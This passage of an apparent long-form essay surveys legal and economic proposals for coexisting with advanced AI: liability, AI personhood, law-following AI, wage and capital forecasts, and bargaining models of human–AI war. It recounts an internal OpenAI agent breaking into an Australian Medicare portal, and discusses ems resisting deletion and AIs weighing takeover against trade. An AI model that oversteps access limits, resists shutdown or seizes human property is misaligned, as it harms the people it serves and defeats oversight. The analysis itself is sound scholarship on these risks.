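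Several legal proposals resemble Hanson's. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American law, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses and wider punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophic risks. It would ease the rules for technologies that have proved safer, as self-driving cars might. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that no court could collect compensation for a true catastrophe, since the defendant would be bankrupt or the courts would have stopped working. It therefore recommends that courts add punitive damages when an AI does a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

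All of these proposals depend on people noticing near misses before any disaster. That is plausible if AIs become more capable in small steps, but much less so in the sudden takeover that worried Yudkowsky, in which the first AI able to deceive its owners might also be able to defeat them. Liability of this kind also needs an owner with some control over the machine. Salib and Goldstein argue that rules designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AIs can operate without human oversight. Hanson's own forecast includes free ems that work for themselves and would have no owner to sue.

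### Making the AI a legal person

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs a limited form of *legal personhood*, with the right to make contracts, hold property and sue over wrongs done to them. They note that corporations already have these rights, although corporations are not human and often pursue goals that other people dislike. Their main argument is a game-theoretic one about trade, covered in "When trade pays better than seizure". Personhood matters for deterrence because an AI with property has something to lose, as Assadi also argues. A fine can then hurt the offending AI, even if it has no owner. Salib and Goldstein think AIs must have these rights before the law imposes duties on them, because duties alone would not deter an AI that already expected to be shut down.

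It is hard to decide what counts as one legal person when an AI can be copied. An AI could keep its savings with one copy and let a penniless copy take the risks, much as a business can put its most hazardous work into a subsidiary with few assets. A victim who won damages against the penniless copy would have nothing to collect. Lawmakers could treat all copies of a model as one person, but then copies working for different customers would pay for one another's offences. They could instead require every AI that trades in its own name to carry insurance, but the limits on insurance cover would then apply again.

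The comparison with corporations is also incomplete. A corporation acts through directors and employees whom the state can fine or imprison separately, and who may refuse an illegal order for fear of punishment. An AI that owned itself might have no such people. Personhood would make an AI with savings cautious about ordinary offences, such as fraud or breach of contract, but it would not deter an AI from a crime large enough to put it beyond the reach of the courts.

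### Building the AI to obey

Developers could also try to make AIs that obey the law whether or not anyone would punish them. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe gave an early definition in *Law-Following AI 1*. A law-following AI complies rigorously with a defined set of human rules, interprets them as a lawyer would, and assumes that they apply to it as they would to a human. It is motivated to comply even if the person it works for does not want it to.

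O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, apply the idea to agents that can do computer work as well as human experts. People use computers to commit crimes, so agents with the same skills will be able to commit them too. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in a critical study called *The Law-Following AI Framework*, explains that the proposal's main legal innovation is to let AI agents bear duties without becoming legal persons. An agent would have a duty not to break into a computer but would gain no right to own one. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that governments should verify that agents will refuse illegal orders before giving the agents official powers.

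Obedience of this kind would remove the problems with deterrence, because it would not matter that an agent has no assets, that its copies do not care about each other, or that the harm exceeds anything a court could collect. But somebody has to build the obedience in and make sure it lasts, which is an alignment problem. A commenter on Hanson's 2009 post about robots and immigrants raised this point, writing that if people can build robots that value obedience to law, there is no obvious reason not to give them other values too.

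One partial answer to the commenter is that law is already written down, and courts have spent centuries settling what it means in hard cases, while no comparable text exists for human values in general. People who disagree about nearly everything else may also agree that machines should obey the law. These advantages make it easier to specify how an AI should behave, but do little to ensure that it behaves that way. Developers still have to find out whether an AI will obey when nobody is watching, or only when it suspects a test. Yudkowsky's worry that an AI's values may change as it modifies itself applies to respect for law as much as to any other value.

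An AI could also obey every law and still be dangerous. If its other goals conflict with what humans want, it has a reason to get the law changed, and it might do so legally, through lobbying and persuasion. Human owners would then lose their property through a valid statute, and the machines enforcing it would be behaving as their designers intended. Law-following AI therefore protects humans best while humans still control lawmaking.

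Hanson hoped that shared law would spare people the task of getting machine values right. His approach may still require many machines to have at least one value, respect for law. Not every machine would need it, since a law-abiding majority could enforce the law against the rest. But copies of one model share its faults, so a failure in a widely used model could cause a large part of that majority to stop respecting the law at once.

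### The law in late 2026

No major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and some American states have passed laws that rule it out. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also denies personhood to animals and features of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also deny AI systems personhood, bar them from owning property or managing companies, and hold their owners and developers responsible for harm the systems cause.

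Courts and legislatures have instead kept the humans and companies behind the machine responsible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

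That does not make developers strictly liable. American victims generally still have to prove that somebody was negligent, unless a defective product injured them. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, goes further for some harms. It counts software as a product, so victims of defective software can claim without proving fault. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

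These rules mainly help someone who has suffered a loss and knows whom to sue. They are less help when an agent breaks into a computer and nobody finds out.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent did this in Australia in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government gave to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small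 test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

The government did not notice. OpenAI's security staff searched through billions of past agent runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. They waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September they emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Its staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it.

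OpenAI had no legal duty to report the breach. In October, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report breaches, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Whether the intrusion itself was a crime is still undecided. According to the headline of a 24 September report by Combs (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI would "face legal consequences". His deputy said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. Five days later, OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The federal police then told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because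 nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports this statement and describes the agent as having broken no current law. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, calls the matter unclear, which is more accurate because no court has considered it.

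By November the government did not expect OpenAI to face criminal penalties, and Albanese was calling the privacy side of the incident minor. In Becker's terms, the penalty was zero apart from embarrassment. The agent had no assets and could not be a defendant, though the company could have been. The authorities knew of the offence only because the company had told them.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, but it did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendations on liability. The reviewers want the government to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, and legal protection for developers who report promptly. They also suggest a new offence for a company that develops a model and "fails to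 take reasonable steps" to stop it doing harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know "the computer was loaded". The government also announced a regulator with power to impose penalties. None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. EconoTimes's *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

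The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubted that fines would work, because AI companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He wanted the people in charge to be criminally liable. On Becker's account, even a rich company will respond to a fine if the expected cost exceeds what it gains from the offence, so the question is whether governments will set fines that high and detect enough offences.

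Detection is the harder part when the developer holds most of the evidence. Suppose a company that reports a breach pays $5 million, and the government has a 5 percent chance of discovering an unreported one. Concealment is then cheaper on average unless the penalty for it exceeds $100 million. Protecting companies that report and giving outside inspectors access to records of what agents do would both lower that figure. The proposed offence would still reach only AIs that have a developer able to take reasonable steps to stop them, so it would not cover the free machines in Hanson's forecast, which would have no such developer.

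## Living on property when machines do the work

Even if the courts keep working and machines respect people's titles to property, humans would need to own enough to live on, because in Hanson's forecast hardly anyone could live on wages. He had worked out the economics long before the 2008 debate.

### Why wages fall

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy human minds into computers before they learned to write intelligent programs. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, but copying one of these "uploads", as he called them, would take little longer than copying any other large file. Hanson expected most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short, to copy themselves quickly, and to compete for work until wages fell. He also expected total wealth to rise, so he thought everyone could do better by accepting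 uploads, or at worst by taxing them. When a critic took him to mean that superior minds would put humans out of work, Hanson answered that his main argument was that uploads would be much cheaper than people, even if they were no more capable.

Hanson later told Gizmodo that an em's wage for a job would be the cost of renting and running its hardware, plus its share of training costs, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose, with invented figures, that hardware for one em costs $1,000 a year and training an em costs $500,000. If 100,000 copies go to work, each has to recover only $5 of the training cost. Ems will then do the job for little more than $1,005 a year, and a human who needs $20,000 a year to live cannot compete. If hardware prices halve five times, the wage drops to about $36. Hanson agreed that minimum wage laws could hold pay up,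 but warned that they could put places that passed them at a disadvantage.

Wages might rise for a long time before they fall. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a simple growth model to show why. At first, machines are expensive and do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. They make people in other jobs more productive, so human wages rise. Once machines are cheap enough to do most jobs, they replace people more than they help them, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Rising pay in the early years of AI is therefore not evidence against Hanson's forecast.

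The economists Trammell and Korinek are less sure that wages would fall. They find that full automation of production would greatly raise growth and reduce the share of income that goes to labour. But total wages equal that share multiplied by total output, which would be growing very fast. If output grows a thousandfold while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 0.6 percent, workers as a group earn ten times as much as before. The economists conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources become.

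### Why owners gain

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, use hammers to explain why owning things pays better once machines can work. A person has two hands, so a third hammer adds little. Similarly, factories and equipment become less valuable when there are too few people to use them, and people's work becomes more valuable. This has kept owners' share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 percent. If machines can also use the hammers, adding more hammers remains worthwhile, and the owners' share rises towards 100 percent.

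Growth then depends on how fast capital can reproduce itself. In the simplest model the growth rate is

*s* × *A* − *δ*,

where *A* is what a unit of capital produces in a year, *s* is the fraction of output that owners reinvest, and *δ* is the fraction of capital that wears out. If capital produces its own value every year, half of the output goes into new capital and a tenth of the old capital wears out, the economy grows by 40 percent a year. Its owners can meanwhile spend the other half of everything it makes. No economy can do this today because *A* falls when capital outgrows the workforce.

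In Hanson's 2001 model, output grows 4.3 percent a year before machine intelligence and around 40 percent a year after it, so the economy doubles every two years instead of every sixteen. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he expected an economy of ems, or emulated human brains, to double every month or so. Ems would do nearly all the work for wages close to subsistence, and humans would retire on investments that grew about as fast as the economy. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib after a conversation with Hanson, reported that they agreed almost completely. Both expected humans to go on living well above subsistence, while machines that vastly outnumbered them earned just enough to keep running.

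### A smaller share of a larger economy

Hanson did not expect humans to keep most of this income, because he doubted that anyone would enforce their claim to it. In "Two Visions of Heritage", a post from 9 December 2008, he compared such a claim to a system in which a few consortiums owned every word or concept and charged people for using them. He thought limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, would probably survive "just to keep peace among future folks", and would bring in enough for humans to live on.

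Humans' share of all wealth can shrink even as they grow richer. Suppose humans earn a return equal to the economy's growth rate, spend a tenth of that return and reinvest the rest. Human wealth then doubles 0.9 times for each doubling of the economy. After *n* doublings of the economy, human wealth has grown by a factor of 2^(0.9*n*), and the human share of all wealth has shrunk by a factor of 2^(0.1*n*).

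| Doublings of the economy | Time at one doubling a month | Human wealth multiplied by | Human share divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 months | 512 | 2 |
| 50 | about 4 years | 35 trillion | 32 |
| 100 | about 8 years | 2^90, or about 10^27 | 1,024 |

After 100 doublings humans own about a thousandth of the share they started with, and are richer than anyone can imagine.

The first rows of the table are a problem for Hanson's argument because they show the human share falling slowly. Humans would own nearly everything when the em economy began, and in *The Age of Em* he guessed that the em era might last only a year or two. At one doubling a month, humans would still own about 44 percent of the world after one year and 19 percent after two. Their share would take five and a half years to fall to 1 percent. So throughout the em era, a small group of retired humans would own a large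 part of an economy in which ems did the work, which is close to the lopsided system that Hanson thought nobody would enforce.

This is also the situation behind Yudkowsky's question about how a poor majority of AIs would replace the old legal system, which Hanson left unanswered in 2008. Human claims can shrink to a tiny fraction early on only if humans spend faster than in the illustration or earn less than other investors, ems own a good part of the economy from the start, or somebody taxes or cancels what humans own. Taxing or cancelling what humans own is the rebellion Yudkowsky was asking about, and Hanson had no rule for where it would stop.

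### When land and energy run short

An economy cannot double 100 times by making more of the same goods. The Earth receives roughly 10,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people now use, enough for about thirteen doublings of energy use. Further growth would have to come from using the same energy better, or from space. Land and energy could therefore become the scarcest things in the economy long before the hundredth doubling, and their prices could rise as fast as the economy grows.

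In that case, human wealth in the illustration grows by a factor of 2^90 but the price of land grows by a factor of 2^100, so humans can buy only about a thousandth as much land as before. Someone who could at first have bought 500 times the land needed to grow their food can now buy about half of what they need.

People who already own the land they live on do not have to buy it, and can sell part of it for a fortune, but they may still owe tax on it. If a government taxes land at 1 percent of its market value each year, the bill rises with the price of land and eventually exceeds the income from the owner's other investments. The owner then has to sell, even though nobody has broken the law. To be safe from rising prices, humans would need to own land and energy supplies outright, under a tax system that does not force them to sell.

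Trammell and Patel think this problem is probably far off. Natural resources now earn about 5 percent of the world's income. That share was much larger in the distant past and shows few signs of rising again. They expect it to rise towards 100 percent only when solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the world. Humans who had kept their land until then would collect a large part of all income. Hanson chose land and sunlight as examples of modest claims that machines would keep respecting, but in a world that crowded, those claims would be large.

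In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson imagined people a century ago who loved working with horses, taught their children to love it too, and could see cars coming. They had good reason to expect to earn less relative to other people. For most purposes that would not matter, because what people can buy depends on their own earnings, not other people's. But they could be outbid for scarce things that everyone wants, such as houses with a sea view. Hanson saw this as a reason to prefer neighbours with different values, since people who like mountains do not bid for houses on the coast. Different values would not stop machines from bidding for energy, however, because they need it whatever their goals.

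Hanson wrote that the horses themselves did far worse than the people who loved them, because most could not earn their keep. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses had only their labour to sell and could not own the fields that fed them. Hanson thought humans could avoid the same fate if they saved modestly now and had secure property rights later. Interest rates had long been high and most wages were far above subsistence, so a small sum saved today could support many descendants.

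### People who own nothing

Fast growth makes even small savings enough to live on. If the economy doubles ten times, $1,000 invested in the average company becomes about $1 million. But this growth does not help people who have nothing invested. Trammell and Patel report that about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022, even indirectly.

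People who own property may own assets that gain little when machines do the work. Houses make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel note that a cheap house does not help to make computers, robots or energy, and that the very rich will not want to buy it. Little of its price comes from the land, since the price of a typical American house would also buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The largest gains will probably go to new AI companies while they are still private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has already risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

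Trammell and Patel measure the result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient for American income is now 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest that full automation could push the coefficient to about 0.95 even if everyone saved equally and earned the same return. In practice the rich save more and earn more on their savings, so the gap would keep widening. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow this way. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when growing capital kept raising wages, but will probably be right about an automated future.

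Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. They have grown quickly by importing equipment that makes their underused workers more productive, but this would not work if nobody needed the workers. Similarly, someone who spent an inheritance could not earn it back by working, and neither could their children.

As a remedy, Trammell and Patel favour a steep tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. The tax would have to be worldwide, because fast growth would make it much harder for one country to tax owners on its own. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, it takes a little over eight years for the investor to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If capital earns 100 percent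 a year, it takes less than a year.

Several readers disputed this forecast. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, challenges both the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero and the claim that only a global capital tax could then contain inequality. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell himself has since examined one way labour might keep its share. He argues that even if machines can do everything and outnumber people, the machines' owners need not earn more than all workers do, because some goods are valuable only if a human provides them. People may want a human priest or a human opponent at chess, and very rich people may spend a large part of their income on such things. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, has similar hopes for people who write and make other content, but he admits that this might be wishful thinking.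 The argument also requires rich humans to be the buyers, because machines that own most of the wealth may not spend it on human company.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi makes the more basic objection that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that the world will go on supporting humans at all. They treat AIs as capital that people own, so the income from AI goes to human shareholders by definition. This ignores the possibility that the AIs will not accept the arrangement. Their essay is therefore a good guide to how humans would divide their property among themselves, but it cannot support Hanson's claim that machines would let humans keep it.

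Hanson cares less about inequality than about whether everybody has enough, and full automation would make it cheap to look after people who own nothing. In an economy a thousand times as large as today's, a tax of 0.1 percent would raise as much as the whole world now produces. The difficult years would come at the start, when wages had already fallen but the economy had not yet grown much. Hanson has proposed insurance that would pay out if robots took most jobs. An insurer could back the policies with shares in companies that would profit from automation, so workers would in effect buy a small stake in it in advance. People too poor to save may also be too poor to pay the premiums, and would depend on charity or on a government still willing to tax on their behalf ("Losing influence while the law still holds").

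### Workers who expect eviction

In a guest post in November 2008, Carl Shulman used Hanson's economics to argue against his conclusion. If ems earn only enough to rent their hardware, a slightly better em can outbid an older one, which then has nothing to run on. Shulman imagined a data centre with millions of copies of one em, all skilled in the same programming language. When a new language replaces it and another em offers to do the work for less, all the copies face deletion at once because they can't pay rent. They are numerous and skilled, and many other ems expect the same thing to happen to them soon. Shulman doubted that they would all accept deletion without resisting while humans drew the profits.

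Owners would be safe if they could reliably make ems obey even when obeying meant the ems would die. But anyone who could do this could also build an em army that would never refuse an order, and might use it to take over the world. Hanson's peaceful economy therefore seems to need ems that are obedient enough to protect human wealth, but not so obedient that they would conquer the world for one owner.

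None of the ways out of this dilemma is certain to work. One is to make eviction less terrible. Hanson explained in *The Age of Em* that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so an em that slowed down a thousandfold could retire for about a thousandth of its old rent. If every em saved enough for such a retirement, losing a job would no longer mean death, and ems would have savings to protect.

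Dispersed ownership of ems would also help. Obedient ems are most dangerous if one owner has far more of them than anyone else. If thousands of rival firms and governments each have some, anyone who attempts conquest will face other obedient ems. This is again Hanson's condition that machine minds arrive gradually and in many hands. Finally, designers might make ems that put the law above their owners' orders. Such ems would accept a lawful eviction but refuse to take part in a coup. This loyalty may be harder to give to an em than to an AI designed from scratch, since an em starts with the motives of the person it copies.

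### Losing part of it

In past upheavals, owners have more often lost part of their property than all of it. In his interview with Filan, Assadi gave two examples of conquerors who did better by leaving people in place. The Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles because Mexicans already agreed on who their rulers were. Some Mongols wanted to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them that taxing the Chinese would bring in more. Neither example is reassuring for humans who have stopped working. The Mongols spared farmers because they could tax their harvests, but retired humans would have only their property to offer.

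President Thomas Jefferson's policy towards American Indians is more worrying, because it was a deliberate plan to take most of their land. Jefferson wanted tribes to give up hunting for modern farming, which by Assadi's estimate needed perhaps a tenth of the land. The government would then acquire the rest through partly forced sales, in exchange for ploughs and training. Assadi thinks this was economically rational, though he does not call it just. Machines might likewise decide that humans could live comfortably on far less than they own.

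States have also taken property while their courts went on working. After the Second World War, the Japanese government bought more than a third of the country's farmland from landlords and sold it to tenants. It paid the landlords in bonds that inflation soon made nearly worthless. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid the slave owners £20 million, while the United States paid most of its slave owners nothing in 1865. If a future government decides that AIs should own themselves, it will also have to decide whether to compensate investors in AI.

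Owners can withstand losing part of their property when growth is fast. An owner who loses 90 percent of everything needs a little over three doublings to regain it, which takes about fifty years in the present economy and less than four months in an em economy that doubles every month. The owner's share of the world's wealth does not recover, but the owner can still afford food. An owner who loses everything has nothing left to grow. Filan asked whether Assadi would predict a war that cost humans something like 10 percent of their property. Assadi thought such a war much more likely if AIs had no property of their own.

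### Giving machines something to lose

Assadi proposes letting AIs own property so that they have an alternative to revolution. His example is an AI that cares only about paperclips. It would like to turn the whole world into paperclips, but a revolution might fail. If it can own property, it could instead take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips with the profits. When there are many AIs and none can win alone, this second plan may produce more paperclips.

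He would give rights to AIs whose desires stay much the same from one situation to another, but he said in the interview that today's models are not ready for this. AIs with these rights could refuse work, demand wages, make contracts and own shares, bonds or land. Humans could own companies, land, data and computers, but no longer the AIs.

Filan suspected that this was secretly a proposal to stop building AI, because no company would pay to train a worker that could keep its wages. Assadi had compared the cost of training to a signing bonus, but he conceded that training is about half of a model's lifetime cost, far more than any signing bonus. He suggested that the law could give the developer part of an AI's earnings, much like a shareholder, or that companies could train AIs that wanted to hand over their wages. The second option would give each company a direct financial reason to solve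 alignment, stronger than the danger of a revolt, which would mostly harm other people. Assadi mentioned the debate in Virginia's legislature after Nat Turner's slave revolt of 1831, in which somebody compared slavery to farming tigers, a business that can be profitable for the farmer but dangerous for the neighbours.

Filan replied that if companies can make AIs that happily give away their wages, they can presumably make AIs that do whatever humans want, and then humans do not need the protection of property. Assadi accepted this for the first AIs, which he expects to be easy to align. But he expects the values of later AIs to drift as people copy some kinds more than others, and by then he wants AIs to depend on a system that protects humans for other reasons. If alignment proves hard from the start, his proposal makes AIs unprofitable and discourages companies from building them, which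 he counts as an advantage.

Filan also worried about chain reactions. If each of 200 AIs independently has a 0.5 percent chance of deciding to seize some human property, the chance that at least one tries is about 63 percent, and once one has succeeded, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He hoped that AIs would police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. He guessed that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement is 5 to 10 percent if the world follows his advice, and perhaps twice that if it does not. Much of the remaining risk comes from a sudden local takeover, which he admits property rights cannot prevent.

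Even if everything goes well, AIs may soon own far more than humans do. A reader asked Salib and Goldstein whether capable AIs with property rights would inevitably end up owning everything. One of the two answered that it depends partly on whether humans keep an advantage in some kind of work ("When trade pays better than seizure"). Assadi accepts that AIs will control most property. He expects them to earn more than humans and invest the difference, and he sees no reason for humans to fight over it.

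Assadi's argument is hard to combine with Hanson's account of wages. If any worker can be copied cheaply, competition pushes its pay down to the cost of running it, and it has nothing left to invest. Hanson used this to argue that freeing AIs would cost their makers little. But for the same reason, the freed AIs would have little to lose, and Assadi's argument depends on their having a lot. Hanson noted that an upload that limited its own copying could turn small savings into a fortune, and an AI with rare skills might do so too. These few would have a stake in secure property, but the great majority of machines would earn only enough to cover their next rent payment.

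Lawmakers could give every new AI some savings. But then anyone could collect more savings by copying AIs, so lawmakers would have to limit copying or give the money to each kind of AI as a group.

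## When trade pays better than seizure

In an exchange in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky put the value of trading with humans at 10 and the value of taking over at 1,000 for an AI with a decisive lead. With a gap that wide, the AI should try to take over even if it will probably fail. If failure leaves it with nothing, trying is better on average than trading whenever the chance of success is above 1 percent.

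Most of the gap comes from the AI's decisive lead. "When one AI's values would decide the outcome" discusses how likely such a lead is. An AI with that lead expects to win, expects the fighting to destroy little, and doesn't need to fear the coalition of enforcers that might protect weak owners in a world of many powerful agents. But the example also makes peace look unattractive. If peace is worth only a hundredth of victory to the AI, humans must be keeping nearly everything, and people who knew they would lose a war would surely offer more. And if 10 is what the AI earns from a single trade, it could earn the same again from the next one. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have explored what happens when humans can offer better terms and when trade lasts a long time.

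### Deals that both sides prefer to war

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have divided between them, so the decision to fight needs explaining. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon addressed this question with what scholars now call the *bargaining model of war*. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human ability.

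Two sides want the same pot of resources. They can divide it peacefully, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes whatever the fighting has not destroyed. If one side would win with probability *p*, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of the pot, fighting is worth

*p* × (1 − *d*)

to that side. An AI that would win with probability 0.99 in a war that destroyed 2 percent of the pot can expect 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. It therefore does better to keep the peace as long as humans hold less than 3 percent. Humans would win with probability 0.01, so fighting is worth just under 1 percent to them, and they do better to accept anything above that. Both sides prefer any division that leaves humans between 1 and 3 percent.

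| AI's chance of winning | Share of the pot that war destroys | Least that humans would accept | Most that the AI would leave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 99% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the last two columns equals the share that war would destroy, because that is what the two sides save by not fighting. A settlement of 3 percent would be plenty in the vast economy that Hanson expected. But the share left to humans shrinks to nothing as an AI's victory becomes certain and causes almost no destruction, which is what a decisive lead amounts to. Certainty alone would still leave humans something, because if war destroys 2 percent of the pot, even an AI that cannot lose does better to leave them anything up to 2 percent than to fight.

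Humans could therefore improve their terms by making war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system that would destroy whatever the AIs value if they took over. Retreating armies have burned their own crops for the same reason. A dead hand system would have to survive sabotage by the AIs it threatened, and it could go off by mistake.

### Why the two sides may fail to agree

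The two sides can reach a deal only if they roughly agree on who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of the pot. The AIs think they would win with probability 0.7, and the humans think they would win with probability 0.6, so at least one side must be too optimistic. The AIs will not accept less than 56 percent of the pot, and the humans will not accept less than 48 percent. These demands add up to 104 percent, so no division can satisfy both.

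Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree in this way. Tests measure how many questions an AI can answer, but nobody knows how to use a test score to estimate its chance of winning a war. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Weapons that work against one side might also be useless against the other, since a germ that kills people does nothing to a computer. People who think of AIs as obedient tools may see no need to bargain with them at all. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

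In the 2025 podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked whether humans and AIs should hold small contests to find out who would win a real war. Salib answered that uncertainty does not cause wars by itself. Two sides that agree the odds are 60 to 40 can still settle on a division, but there is a danger of war when their estimates differ. Filan suggested that thorough tests of what AIs can do might give much the same information with less tension.

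Even if both sides agree about the odds, each has to trust the other to keep the deal, and that is hard when power is shifting. Suppose AIs would win a war now with probability 0.3 but a year from now with probability 0.9, and war would again destroy 20 percent of the pot. Humans who fight now can expect to hold 56 percent from then on. If they wait, the AIs will expect 72 percent from fighting and will not settle for less, so humans will keep at most 28 percent. The AIs would be willing to promise humans 60 percent forever, but they would have no reason to keep the promise once they were stronger. Humans are therefore tempted to attack while they are still likely to win, and AIs that understand this are tempted to attack first.

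Thucydides explained the war between Athens and Sparta by a shift in power, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent one. Goldstein thinks AI could bring larger and faster shifts. AIs improve as developers add data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. When power shifts slowly, two sides can often keep adjusting their terms. The gradual arrival of AI that Hanson expected would therefore make bargains easier to keep, and it would also make a takeover harder.

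Some deals would shift power between humans and AIs. An AI that lets humans keep an off switch will be weaker in every later negotiation. Humans who let AIs improve themselves have the same problem. Goldstein compares such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground can threaten the other side.

If a war began, it might also be hard to limit. Human armies have sometimes stopped at a coastline or spared civilians. Such limits work as Schelling points, which each side can expect the other to recognize, because both sides have coastlines and civilians. AIs may have neither. Goldstein suggests giving them territory of their own and letting them take part in democratic politics. He also recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities, which deals more directly with the problem of trust. Territory might make that problem worse, since land is also a source of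 power.

### Many small trades instead of one fight

Salib and Goldstein look for a different way to make promises believable. An AI that expects its owner to replace it has a reason to resist. But if it merely injures one executive or escapes from one company, it can expect a much wider response, because courts and police will back the owner. Both sides therefore have reason to make any attack as decisive as possible. The authors describe the result as a game in which humans and AIs each act as a single player:

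| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Against a peaceful opponent, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against an attacker it brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers are arbitrary. Salib and Goldstein apply the game only to AIs of moderate power, because humans can switch off a weak AI and a strong enough one has nothing to fear from attacking.

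A law against deleting AIs might keep the peace, but the arrangement would be fragile. In one example, humans still make the AIs work for them but treat them somewhat better, so that AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone. But AIs need more than 1,000 to stay peaceful, and humans need more than 3,000 to keep to the arrangement, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough. Every improvement in the AIs' treatment also leaves humans with less, which gives AIs a reason to doubt that the improvement will last.

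The two sides could not sign a peace treaty either, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose ordinary contracts, which are small enough for courts to handle. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for time on a company's computers. Without courts, a small deal like this is a prisoner's dilemma too. Each side gets 3 if both keep their word, but if one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the victim can sue, the cheat ends up with 2, so both keep their word. AIs would also need the right to own property, or they could not keep what they earned. They would need the right to sue over damage as well, or people could extort good terms from an AI by threatening to destroy it.

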